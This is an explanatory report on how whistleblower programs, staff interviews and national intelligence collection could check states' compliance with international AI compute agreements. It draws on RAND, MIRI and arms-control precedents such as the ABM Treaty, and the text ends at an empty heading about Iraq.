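# Insiders and intelligence agencies as checks on AI compute agreements

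## AI compute agreements and the three checks that rely on people

An AI compute agreement is a deal in which states accept limits on how they use very large amounts of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence. Building an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and so does serving it to a mass public. The chips are expensive and sit in large data centers, so regulators have something physical to count. States that sign will want to know whether the others are complying. Equipment in or near the chips could provide some of the evidence. The rest would come from people: employees who report violations, staff who answer inspectors' questions, and intelligence agencies' sources.

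*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme of six largely independent methods for checking agreements of this kind, three of which rely on people. Most of its authors work at RAND, an American think tank.

### What an agreement would limit

One of the example rules concerns frontier models, defined as models trained with large-scale compute. Before a developer puts such a model into wide use, it must run agreed tests of how much the model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the results point to an unmanageable risk, the developer must reduce the risk and show through further tests that it has done so before large-scale use can begin.

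Compute use is "large-scale" in this scheme when it equals what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Baker and colleagues avoided tying the threshold to any particular chip, since industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. They think a real agreement could set the threshold much higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025. The agreement doesn't cover compute use below the threshold. This spares small firms and private computers from inspection, but it leaves a gap, since a dangerous model might do harm even when only a few people run it.

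Other rules could halt work on a model while its risks are unmanageable, restrict military models, or require developers to disclose what they have trained. Much of the checking would be the same in each case, because the inspecting side has to find out which models, data and code the chips handled. Even a rule that can be verified may be ineffective, because a state could prove that it trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations and the model could still be dangerous.

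Counting chips is less intrusive than accounting for electricity, which has too many other uses, or for algorithms and data, which fit into a small space.

### Why rivals would want it checked

Suppose one state tests its models carefully and its rival does not. If the rival's model then helps a terrorist group build a weapon, the careful state may suffer too, and it will have weakened its own AI industry in the meantime. A government may therefore refuse any limit that it cannot see the other side keeping. Baker and colleagues believe that fear of one-sided restraint already affects policy. In their reading, American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have backed away from stricter rules to avoid falling behind each other. They take some hope from the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was followed by fairly quick cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

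Even good verification may not be enough to bring about an agreement. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) argues that arms control for AI is unlikely soon because cheating would be hard to detect, states would hesitate to disclose what their systems can do, and great powers are reluctant to accept limits when nobody knows how large the military advantage from AI will be. The wider climate is also poor, as New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Verification could address the first of these problems and perhaps ease the second, but it would not persuade a government that doesn't want any limits.

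### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No binding agreement to limit AI computing appears to exist as of December 2026. The nearest thing is a dialogue on AI between the United States and China, first held during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. War on the Rocks classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that they have no enforcement or verification mechanism.

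The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns the use of force and does not limit compute. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor it. The September announcement had promised a further exchange on AI by November. Bessent said before the trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists shared practices for testing advanced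 models among the dialogue's aims. Press coverage does not make clear whether a separate session took place.

So far, researchers have addressed verification more than governments have. The official summaries of the September summit quoted in War on the Rocks cover risks, misuse, human control and incidents, but not how either side would check the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. It concludes that workable arrangements need more research, more testing and contact with the authorities on both sides. The politics are unfavourable for now. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*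 that the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows.

Governments already restrict large-scale compute, but unilaterally. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. An export control doesn't need the target state's consent, but a compute agreement does, and so do several of the ways to check compliance with one.

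### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security for the roles in an agreement. The Prover is the state or company that must show it is keeping the agreement, and the Verifier is the state or outside body that checks. In a deal between two powers, each would be both Prover and Verifier.

Checking starts with a declaration, in which the Prover reports the large groups of AI chips it owns and what it does with them. Ownership is the less sensitive part; during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Use is far more sensitive because the declaration would include training data, code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The scheme therefore assumes technology that lets a Verifier test this material while learning little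 more than whether it passed.

The Verifier must then establish four things, called subgoals. Under the example rule, a Prover could cheat on each in a different way.

1. The Prover reports its declared uses accurately. A cheat might submit a harmless model for testing and claim that this is the one serving the public, while the chips run a stronger one.
2. The declared uses have the properties that the agreement requires. Here the declaration may be perfectly honest. The Prover openly declares the stronger model and hopes that nobody notices it never passed its tests.
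3. Known data centers have no undeclared uses. A cheat might declare one approved model and quietly give a third of the building's chips to another.
4. No large clusters of chips are hidden. The untested model could run in a data center that the Prover never declared, or across many small sites that together hold thousands of chips.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can remain, because every large use of compute is either declared or undeclared and the list covers both. The one gap is that a Prover could stay just under the threshold on two counts at once, say with some spare chips in a known building and some more in a secret one, and so reach a large total. The proposed remedy is to set lower thresholds for the separate checks, for instance at half the level for the agreement as a whole.

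A sensible cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four chances, not their average. Suppose, for illustration, that a Verifier would detect 90 percent of violations of the first three kinds but only 30 percent of hidden clusters. The Prover would then build a hidden cluster, and the overall chance of detection would be about 30 percent, however good the equipment in the declared data centers.

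### Six layers, three of them human

Baker and colleagues use "verification layer" to mean a set of similar methods that together cover all four subgoals. Each layer, if states built it fully, could verify an agreement on its own. Building several would provide redundancy.

Three layers use hardware. Security features inside the AI chips could keep signed records of what the chips have run. Network taps could intercept a sample of the data passing between chips, to be compared with the Prover's declaration. Analog sensors such as power meters could reveal whether chips are doing more work than the Prover declared, while separate trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work.

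The personnel-based layers start from a different idea, that large groups find it hard to keep secrets. Whistleblower programs give employees a protected way to report a violation to the Verifier. In interviews, the Verifier questions staff and looks for slips and contradictions. In national intelligence activities, a state's agencies look for violations through human sources, intercepted communications and hacking. The paper lists satellite images separately, among 15 supplementary methods that it describes as too narrow or too easy to evade.

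Each of these layers uses a single method for all four subgoals, which is unusual. For example, an electrician who wired a secret building could report it through the same program as an engineer who falsified a declaration. The hardware layers need an additional method for hidden clusters, such as tracking chips from the factory onward, because a Verifier can't use a power meter to monitor a building it doesn't know exists.

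The authors list these advantages and drawbacks for the three:

| Layer | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Fairly simple; precedents exist; ready to put into practice | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews of personnel | Fairly simple; precedents exist | Unclear effectiveness, which depends on whether accomplices can lie without detection |
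| National intelligence activities | Precedents exist; a state may be able to act alone | More adversarial; harder for third parties to verify; unclear effectiveness |

Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of all three layers unclear, but they call only intelligence activities "more adversarial" and "harder for third parties to verify". They say whistleblower programs and interviews work best with the Prover's cooperation. They also warn that governments could abuse better lie-detection technology, which might make interviews more reliable, and they do not recommend developing it.

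The main advantage of the human layers is that states could set them up fairly quickly, while the hardware layers still face unsolved engineering and security problems. Some hardware layers may require new chips, and the paper estimates that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion. It also predicts that a determined Prover could get around the hardware until there is real progress on these problems. An agreement reached in a hurry would therefore have to rely on the human layers at first, even though it is uncertain how well they work.

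The list of drawbacks comes from a RAND working paper, released to share early ideas and invite comments before formal peer review or professional editing. Its authors reviewed published literature and interviewed 18 experts, whom they asked to point out errors and omissions or to answer narrower technical questions. They then judged each method on its effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, speed of setup and cost. This is a reasonable approach to a field with almost no practical experience to study, but the resulting comparison of layers is qualitative and gives no figures for how often a whistleblower program or a spy would catch a violation. The interviewees came from computer security, hardware, machine learning, AI policy and international relations, and the paper doesn't mention any from intelligence work. Its table of open research problems also has no entries for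 the three human layers, partly because the research was unclassified.

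## How whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence collection would work

A large AI project typically takes hundreds of people, and many more build the data centers, make the chips and pay the invoices. A state that breaks a compute agreement on that scale needs some of these people to help and the rest not to notice or not to talk. The personnel-based layers (whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence collection) are three ways for a Verifier to learn what these people know.

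Whistleblower programs also protect the hardware layers. To weaken the security features inside an AI chip, a state needs someone to design the flaw, tamper with the chip or slip an altered design into the factory. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because the change needs several approvals and testers look for anomalies. Few people have the skill to attack chips. An academic estimated that perhaps a handful of American groups do this very well, and said they know each other. A Verifier might be able to identify most such researchers and give them a chance to report.

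### Who means to talk, and who has to agree

Whistleblowers reveal violations of a compute agreement deliberately, while interviewees who reveal them usually do so by accident, when they are trying to lie. Intelligence agencies can get deliberate disclosures from recruited agents and unintended ones from an engineer's tapped phone. They may not need an insider at all if they can break into the right computer.

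The layers also differ in how much cooperation they need from the Prover. Interviews depend on its consent, because inspectors can't question staff whom the Prover keeps away from them. Intelligence agencies may succeed without its consent. Whistleblower programs fall in between. People can contact a foreign government without permission, and a Verifier could advertise a reward on its own, but Baker and colleagues point out that some practices that would make a program effective, such as regular meetings with employees, require the Prover's cooperation. They think the Prover might cooperate because a formal program can look legitimate in a way that spying does not.

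### Whistleblower programs

An employee could report AI work that breaks the rules, a false declaration or an attempt to defeat another verification method. But the Prover may be a state that can watch its citizens and block or alter their messages. Encrypted connections and anonymity networks such as Tor protect messages in transit, but they do little for someone who works under a camera or on a computer that the state has compromised.

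Baker and colleagues therefore propose meeting in person. The Verifier would physically secure a building, perhaps an office near the Prover's own, and the agreement would oblige the Prover to send relevant employees there for occasional short visits. Colleagues would go too, so a visit wouldn't identify anyone as an informant. Every visit would last the same time, so the Prover couldn't guess who had talked from how long each person stayed. The Verifier would also need strict internal procedures to keep identities secret.

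Sending every employee would be impractical for the larger suppliers. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have around 100,000 employees each. Limiting the visits to the most relevant staff makes them manageable but loses some coverage. Online channels could partly restore it for people whom the state doesn't watch closely.

If the Prover picks the visitors, it could leave out people who know too much or send impostors. The Verifier can compare the names with publication records and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. An impostor could also report the deception, though the Prover would presumably choose people who are unlikely to do so.

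Once inside, an employee may have nothing to report because they don't know that anything is wrong. An engineer who spent a month training a model on 2,000 chips may have no idea that the employer declared 500. The employee needs to see the declaration to spot the error, but the declaration contains secrets that the Verifier is not supposed to read. The paper's "low-tech" solution uses an ordinary computer in a supervised room:

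1. The Prover loads some of its declared information onto the computer, such as training code and records of how it divided compute among projects. Model weights would usually need a larger system.
2. The employee reads the parts that concern their own work. One representative of the Prover and one of the Verifier stay in the room, positioned so that neither can see the screen or keyboard.
3. The Verifier can ask whether the declaration fits what the employee knows.
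4. The Verifier extracts only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them, and compares it with the hash of what the Prover has declared elsewhere.

This arrangement lets the Verifier confirm that the employee reviewed the material, and lets the Prover see that its rival has not read its code. The Prover's representative also can't tell what the employee is looking at, which makes the employee harder to intimidate. Without the hash, a Prover could show its staff an accurate declaration and give the Verifier a false one.

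The two sides would agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. An employee could describe the violation in general terms and include enough information to investigate further, but could not hand over models, data or code, except through technology that keeps them confidential. The limits would also apply to the Verifier. If both sides know which questions it may ask, the Prover can find out from its own employees whether the Verifier pressed them for trade secrets. However, questioning employees about their visits also gives the Prover an opportunity to find out who talked.

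Rewards could make people more willing to report. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, offers as a direct model the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) program, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. A compute agreement would need a different source of money, since a state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine. Rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. A whistleblower with true information about a well-hidden site might then wait a long time for payment.

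Safety may matter more than money to someone who reports their own government to a rival. Baker and colleagues list asylum as a possible incentive, and Scher would extend it to the whistleblower's family, which makes sense if relatives at home would otherwise be punished. Training, hiring practices and public support from leaders could also encourage people to report. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which CIA Director Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

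Baker and colleagues caution that these measures may not be enough. A determined Prover could choose loyal accomplices and tell each person only what their task requires (compartmentalization). If AI systems take over much of the engineering, there will also be fewer people to approach. One proposed response is to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would then be another potential whistleblower.

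### Interviews

Interviews can also catch people who know about a violation and intend to hide it. For example, a Prover might give a third of a data center's chips to an undeclared model and claim that those chips stood idle for repairs in March. The manager, an engineer and a technician might agree to tell the same story. An inspector could question them separately about what broke, who fixed it and when the chips came back into use. Because they have no real repair to remember, they would have to rehearse these details or make them up on the spot, and their answers may conflict with each other or with the declaration.

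An inspector can use such a contradiction to decide which maintenance records to request, but it doesn't prove a violation, since honest people also misremember dates. Baker and colleagues claim only that interviewees who collude "may struggle" to lie convincingly.

Many of the people worth interviewing also know how the Prover trains its models, which a rival would like to learn. The proposal would therefore restrict inspectors to a narrow set of agreed questions, similar to those in the whistleblower program. In the example, an inspector could ask when the chips were idle but not what the company's newest training method is. However, a Prover that knows the range of questions can prepare its staff for them.

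The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors the right to interview personnel at the facilities they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose holding interviews in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. An official from the employee's own country may do little harm if the inspector is looking for holes in a prepared story, but an employee who is thinking of telling the truth is unlikely to do so in front of that official.

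Baker and colleagues understandably do not recommend developing better lie detection, since a government could use a dependable lie detector on political opponents as well as on engineers. Scher, by contrast, lists research into it as one of 28 options, to screen high-risk researchers and officials who might know about secret projects. He ranks it seventh of eight methods for finding such projects. He acknowledges that scientists have not established the polygraph as a reliable screening tool, although the CIA and the National Security Agency require it for all personnel. Still, he thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. He warns that governments could misuse some of the methods he lists for political repression, and that some may prove undesirable.

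### Intelligence collection

Agencies could combine human intelligence (from people such as recruited agents and defectors), signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and cyber intelligence (access to computers and networks). An official might reveal why a government wants a secret cluster, an intercepted call might show who is supplying it, and a stolen purchase record might show the number of chips. Scher adds financial intelligence, which could detect chip rentals or hiring.

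He also distinguishes between watching organizations already under suspicion and finding ones that nobody has identified. To find them, agencies might first identify the people and organizations likely to be involved, much as they have when searching for secret weapons programs. Scher expects AI research to be harder to find than those programs, because only chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. However, his paper is about a ban on certain kinds of research. An agreement on large-scale compute concerns thousands of chips, which are harder to hide.

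Baker and colleagues assign intelligence collection to states for two reasons. First, states have spent decades or longer building up their intelligence services, and international agencies have not. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Second, authorizing an international body to spy would expose states to a new intelligence risk, whereas they already live with spying by other states.

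A country with a weak intelligence service would have to rely on a stronger one. One suggestion is that in an agreement that includes the United States and China, a third country might trust each of the two to catch the other's violations, since each has an interest in doing so. That reasoning fails if both decide to overlook each other's violations, and it doesn't help the third country judge whether an accusation is true.

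*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote and bases his analysis on, divides the work similarly. Its technical body would rely mainly on member states for key intelligence, but the treaty would not require them to spy. The body would have to keep this intelligence confidential and convince intelligence services that sharing it poses little risk to their methods. The draft also protects whistleblowers, because states may struggle to detect secret projects even with their own monitoring.

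### An undeclared cluster, from the inside

Suppose a state declares all its large data centers except one. It diverts several thousand AI chips from declared orders, installs them in a building registered as a warehouse, and trains a model that it would otherwise have to submit for testing. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of people who would have information about such a violation. The groups in the table below come from their list, and the right-hand column gives an example of what each might know.

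| People involved | What they might know |
|---|---|
| Officials who decide on or coordinate the violation | The plan and its purpose |
| AI researchers and engineers | That they are training an undeclared model, or changing a permitted project to hide it |
| Staff who design and set up the cluster | How many chips it has |
| Construction, maintenance and security staff | Where the building is and how much cooling it needs |
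| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | Where the deliveries went |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Which payments match no declared site |
| People who defeat other checks | How the chips escaped tracking, or how someone broke the locks meant to disable them |

A false declaration involves only AI staff, officials and people who defeat other checks, while a hidden cluster also involves builders and suppliers. This is encouraging because hidden clusters are where the hardware layers need the most outside help. But many of the people in the table wouldn't know they had seen a violation. An electrician, for example, can wire a building without learning that the government left it out of a declaration to a foreign power.

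The whistleblower program would have trouble reaching the warehouse staff because its visits depend on a list of relevant employees, and a Prover would be very unlikely to include guards from a building that officially stores furniture. It has a better chance with people who also work in the declared part of the industry. A logistics manager at a chip supplier might read on the supervised computer that 4,000 chips went to a known data center, and remember sending them somewhere else. The electrician could still use an anonymous online channel, but only after learning that the program exists and what it is looking for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also suggests encouraging reports from contractors and local residents, who might notice heavy power lines going into an ordinary warehouse.

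Interviewers face the same difficulty, because they question people the Prover makes available. They would have to look for traces of the secret project in the declared ones. If a declaration names sixty people on a project and several of them separately describe a team of forty, an inspector would want to know where the other twenty work. A procurement officer might give a figure for chip deliveries that doesn't match the declared stock. The inspector could ask about team sizes and chip deliveries without learning anything about how the models work.

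An intelligence agency could target everyone in the table, including the officials who would never visit the Verifier's office. It could recruit one of them, intercept calls to a cooling supplier or copy the purchase records. Wasil and colleagues also mention construction activity and personnel movements as possible signs of a concealed data center. The agency would still have to work out where to look, and the Prover's security service would be trying to stop it.

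The Prover's best defense is probably to keep the group small, vet its members and watch them. Hiding the building would make this harder. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data center placed underwater to avoid satellites. Few companies have built one, and hiring any of them would bring in new people who could talk. An underground site would probably cost more and need more accomplices than an ordinary one. Spreading the chips over many small sites would make satellite images and inspections less useful, but whistleblowers and agents could still report the sites.

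If the logistics manager reports missing chips, the Verifier still has to establish what is in the warehouse. Wasil and colleagues suggest that intelligence services could support or refute a whistleblower's claims, and that a report could trigger an on-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, although according to Scher no state has used that power. If an AI agreement had no similar provision, the Prover could deny the allegation and refuse to let inspectors in.

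### How the other proposals compare

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods largely by whose permission they need. They put whistleblowers under "national technical means", the methods a state can use on its own. In arms control, that term usually refers to satellites and other remote monitoring, so they are using it broadly. They put interviews under inspections of AI developers, which require the suspected state's consent.

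Baker and colleagues, by contrast, design a whistleblower program around cooperation. Wasil and colleagues worry that the Prover could physically or digitally prevent employees from contacting the Verifier. Their remedy is regular in-person contact, such as interviews, which would also require the Prover's permission. A state can run a whistleblower program without the Prover's cooperation, but it would be weaker than a cooperative program with a secured building.

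They are also more explicit about what can go wrong with the reports, and they expect violators to respond with secrecy and smaller organizations. A whistleblower may be biased, lie or know only part of the story, and fear of retaliation may keep others silent. A state could also evade inspections by moving AI development to an organization it has not registered as a developer. Inspectors would then interview the wrong staff.

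Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both whistleblower programs and interviews as "High", estimating that governments would need less than a year to design and implement them. They rate the use of cyber tools to assess a secret AI project as "Medium", estimating that it would take one to three years to put into practice.

A rating of "High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. Their estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. A program that governments could open within a year might still catch very few violators. Scher and Thiergart do expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, but they base this on precedent and on the range of claims people can check. For example, an employee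 can say whether a company is keeping a loosely worded safety promise, which would be difficult to measure with equipment.

For hidden data centers, the study relies more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on finding the buildings. In the warehouse example, the aim would be to notice that the chips were missing before anyone had to talk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California organization whose team produced the study, published a short version in 2026. That version, the *Summary*, keeps whistleblower programs in the main text but moves interviews to a footnote, which says they "may also be helpful".

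Scher, who works at MIRI, now considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering likely to be the most effective ways of detecting covert projects. He proposes that several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. This would be cheap, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. He also lists sting operations, in which investigators pretend to run a secret project and see who offers to work for it or rent it chips.

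All these authors favor whistleblowing, but they did not reach that view independently. Wasil and colleagues credit Mauricio Baker, lead author of the RAND paper, with the idea of regular meetings with employees. Scher and Thiergart cite the same paper, then unpublished, as previous work on whistleblower programs. Scher also wrote or co-wrote three of the proposals, counting the draft treaty. Their agreement shows that the idea has spread among a small group of researchers, but it adds little evidence that a whistleblower program would work against a hostile state.

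## Why intelligence collection is called more adversarial

Baker and colleagues list "more adversarial" as a drawback of intelligence activities in a table, without defining it. On the simplest reading, it means that the state being monitored hasn't consented to the method, though the method can still work well. A Prover that signs an agreement that includes a whistleblower program has agreed to send employees to the Verifier's office, and it may have agreed to interviews as well. It might dislike both and coach its staff beforehand. But no state agrees to let a rival recruit its officials or break into its networks, and its security service will try to stop anyone who does, even if the state is complying fully with the agreement.

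Intelligence collection is called more adversarial because agencies do it without asking for anyone's consent. The 28 methods in Scher's 2026 paper on checking a ban on AI research vary widely in how much consent they involve. Interviews on agreed questions are among the more cooperative methods. So are full-time auditors inside AI companies, whose precedent is the resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Search warrants are harder to accept, because the person whose office is searched has no say. Scher suggests that an international judge could approve them, and that the host country could consent to the judge's appointment.

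Sting operations and false-flag recruitment, in which the recruiter pretends to work for someone else, are probably the most adversarial methods on the list. Scher points out that police already use stings against drug dealers, terrorists and people trying to buy materials for weapons of mass destruction. But police normally do this on their own territory. If American officers posed as the organizers of a secret Chinese AI project and tried to hire engineers in Shanghai, Beijing would see a foreign service recruiting its citizens for illegal work, and would wonder what else the officers wanted from them. Scher puts stings last among his eight methods for finding covert projects, whereas he considers whistleblowers minimally invasive and hard for a government to misuse.

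### When a whistleblower looks like a spy

A whistleblower program is less adversarial than spying only if the Prover can tell the two apart. The logistics manager in the earlier example knows that 4,000 chips never reached the data center where the Prover declared them. If she tells the Verifier during an agreed visit to its office, she is a whistleblower. If she tells a foreign diplomat in a restaurant, her government will probably treat her as a spy, especially if it has classified the site where the chips went. The information and the damage to the Prover are the same in both cases.

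The main difference is that the Prover gave permission in advance for the first conversation, within agreed limits on what an employee may disclose. It would also matter who directs the employee. Suppose the Verifier sends a manager back to copy next month's shipping records, and later asks her for training code. She has then become an agent, even though the first meeting was proper. Offers of money or asylum don't distinguish the two cases, because intelligence agencies can offer their sources both.

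The usual precedents for whistleblowing are less useful for compute agreements than they seem. An American who reports an employer to the SEC is informing their own government, which also enforces the rules against retaliation. Schlesinger told CIA employees to report improper activities to him, their own director. Under a compute agreement, an employee may be reporting their own state to its main rival, and would then depend for legal protection on the government they had accused.

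A treaty could require each party to change its criminal law so that a report within the agreed limits is not a crime. A state that planned to cheat could still sign, then prosecute the employee who made the report for something else, which is one reason the offer of asylum matters.

It is difficult to decide whether an agreement should protect anonymous tips. A guard at an undeclared site may have no way to report a violation except an online message. If the agreement protects only what people say during official visits, the guard has to commit a crime to send that message. If it protects every message to the Verifier, the Prover loses much of its control over what employees disclose. States would have to settle this in the agreement itself, and a Prover with valuable models would probably push for the narrower rule.

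### The case against spying on a treaty partner

The lack of consent would be a mere matter of manners if it didn't affect the agreement. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Spying exposes secrets that have nothing to do with compliance.
2. The Prover cannot tell a spy who is checking the agreement from one who is stealing its models.
3. It therefore tightens secrecy around its AI work.
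4. Tighter secrecy makes the agreement harder to check.

Spying clearly exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who keeps to agreed questions might learn how many chips were idle in March. An agency that taps the data center manager's phone may learn that too, along with the names of military customers and the manager's private political views, and it has little reason to discard any of this information.

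Confusion between monitoring and theft is a bigger problem for AI than for most weapons, because copying a model's weights is enough to steal the model, whereas photographing a missile silo doesn't give anyone a missile. An intruder looking for chip purchase records may be on the same network as one looking for weights, and the Prover's security staff have no good way to tell which they have found.

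Rivals already spy on each other, so a state with advanced AI models should assume that someone is trying to steal them and guard them closely, with or without an agreement. This weakens the third premise a good deal, since only the additional secrecy counts against using intelligence for verification. Some of the problem remains, because an agreement would give agencies a new reason to spend money on penetrating AI companies, and could give them new access if their officers traveled as inspectors.

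The last step is the most damaging if the others hold. A state that keeps the agreement but fears theft would restrict and watch its staff much as a cheating state would. Fewer people would then know enough to report anything, and outsiders would struggle to tell its secrecy from a cheating state's. Baker and colleagues mention that a Verifier could presume a violation when a Prover refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is sound only if honest states rarely refuse.

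### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating doesn't by itself explain why states seldom limit their weapons, because a state could always open its territory to inspectors to prove that it was complying. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Any deal must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating (transparency), but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal (security).

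In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still notices it with probability τ. *S* is the value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with what it would get after being punished. If we leave out the discount on future payoffs, a deal that relies on spies and satellites can hold when

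[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, either because the new weapon appears or because the watching state notices a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ is 0.1, *k* is 2, *S* is 20 and *G* is 100. The watching state needs to notice at least a third of failed attempts. If the prize, *G*, doubles to 200, it needs to notice about 89 percent of them. States that expect advanced AI to bring a decisive advantage would therefore need very good monitoring.

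If spies and satellites can reveal enough, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, in which neither has to admit inspectors. If not, the states must open themselves up, which puts their security at risk. They cannot make a deal if no degree of openness is both revealing enough and safe enough.

This account partly reverses the complaint about spying. In the model, unilateral intelligence is assumed to be happening already, and only *cooperative* monitoring makes the Prover more vulnerable. The interwar naval treaties signed in Washington and London fit this account. They limited large warships without providing for inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction, which took years and usually happened in the open. American officials considered such ships "easy to count and difficult to hide". Limits on armies and air forces would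 have required inspectors, and Britain resisted them. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements (SALT I) once satellites made unilateral monitoring good enough.

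A large data center resembles a battleship in size and construction time, but it looks like any other data center, and its chips can run permitted and forbidden models equally well. Coe and Vaynman expect closed deals to be harder for anything with a close civilian equivalent. Spying alone therefore seems unlikely to support a strict compute agreement, so the Prover would have to accept some openness.

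The negotiations over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty suggest how a country might allow inspections while protecting its secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of nearly any missile-related site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second round it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Agreed questions and the supervised computer in the whistleblower program serve a similar purpose.

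The model assumes that spying may detect arming but doesn't otherwise change the balance of power. Spies who steal AI model weights do change it. The naval treaties are therefore good evidence that states can tolerate foreign agents who count ships, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate hackers inside their AI companies.

### What states have agreed to tolerate

Cold War treaties went further than tolerating some unilateral monitoring, and actually protected it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Article XII has three parts:

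- Each side was to check compliance with its own national technical means, used in line with "generally recognized principles of international law".
- Each side promised "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party" when the other used them in that way.
- Each side also promised "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". It didn't have to change its existing practices for building or repairing weapons.

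The Department of State (1972) told President Nixon that the second promise would, for example, prohibit interfering with an orbiting satellite that was checking the treaty. The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where one side could raise a suspicion based on its own monitoring and the other could supply information to clear it up. The promises lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

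Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START authorize national technical means and forbid interference with them. He cites this to support using intelligence agencies to search for covert AI projects, but the precedent covers only part of what the agencies would do. Article XII does not list permitted methods, and the condition about international law makes it a poor basis for protecting a recruited agent or a burglary. Moscow could arrest an American spy in a missile factory without obviously breaching its promise not to interfere with satellites.

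In a compute agreement, satellites would have the best claim to protection, but they would only be a supplement. Human sources and hacking could reveal much more about what the chips are doing, but a Prover would be least willing to protect them. The ban on deliberate concealment may be the more useful part of Article XII to copy. States could promise not to hide data centers from satellites. They could perhaps also promise not to classify information about a violation, which would help the guard with an anonymous tip too.

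### Spying under cover of inspection in Iraq

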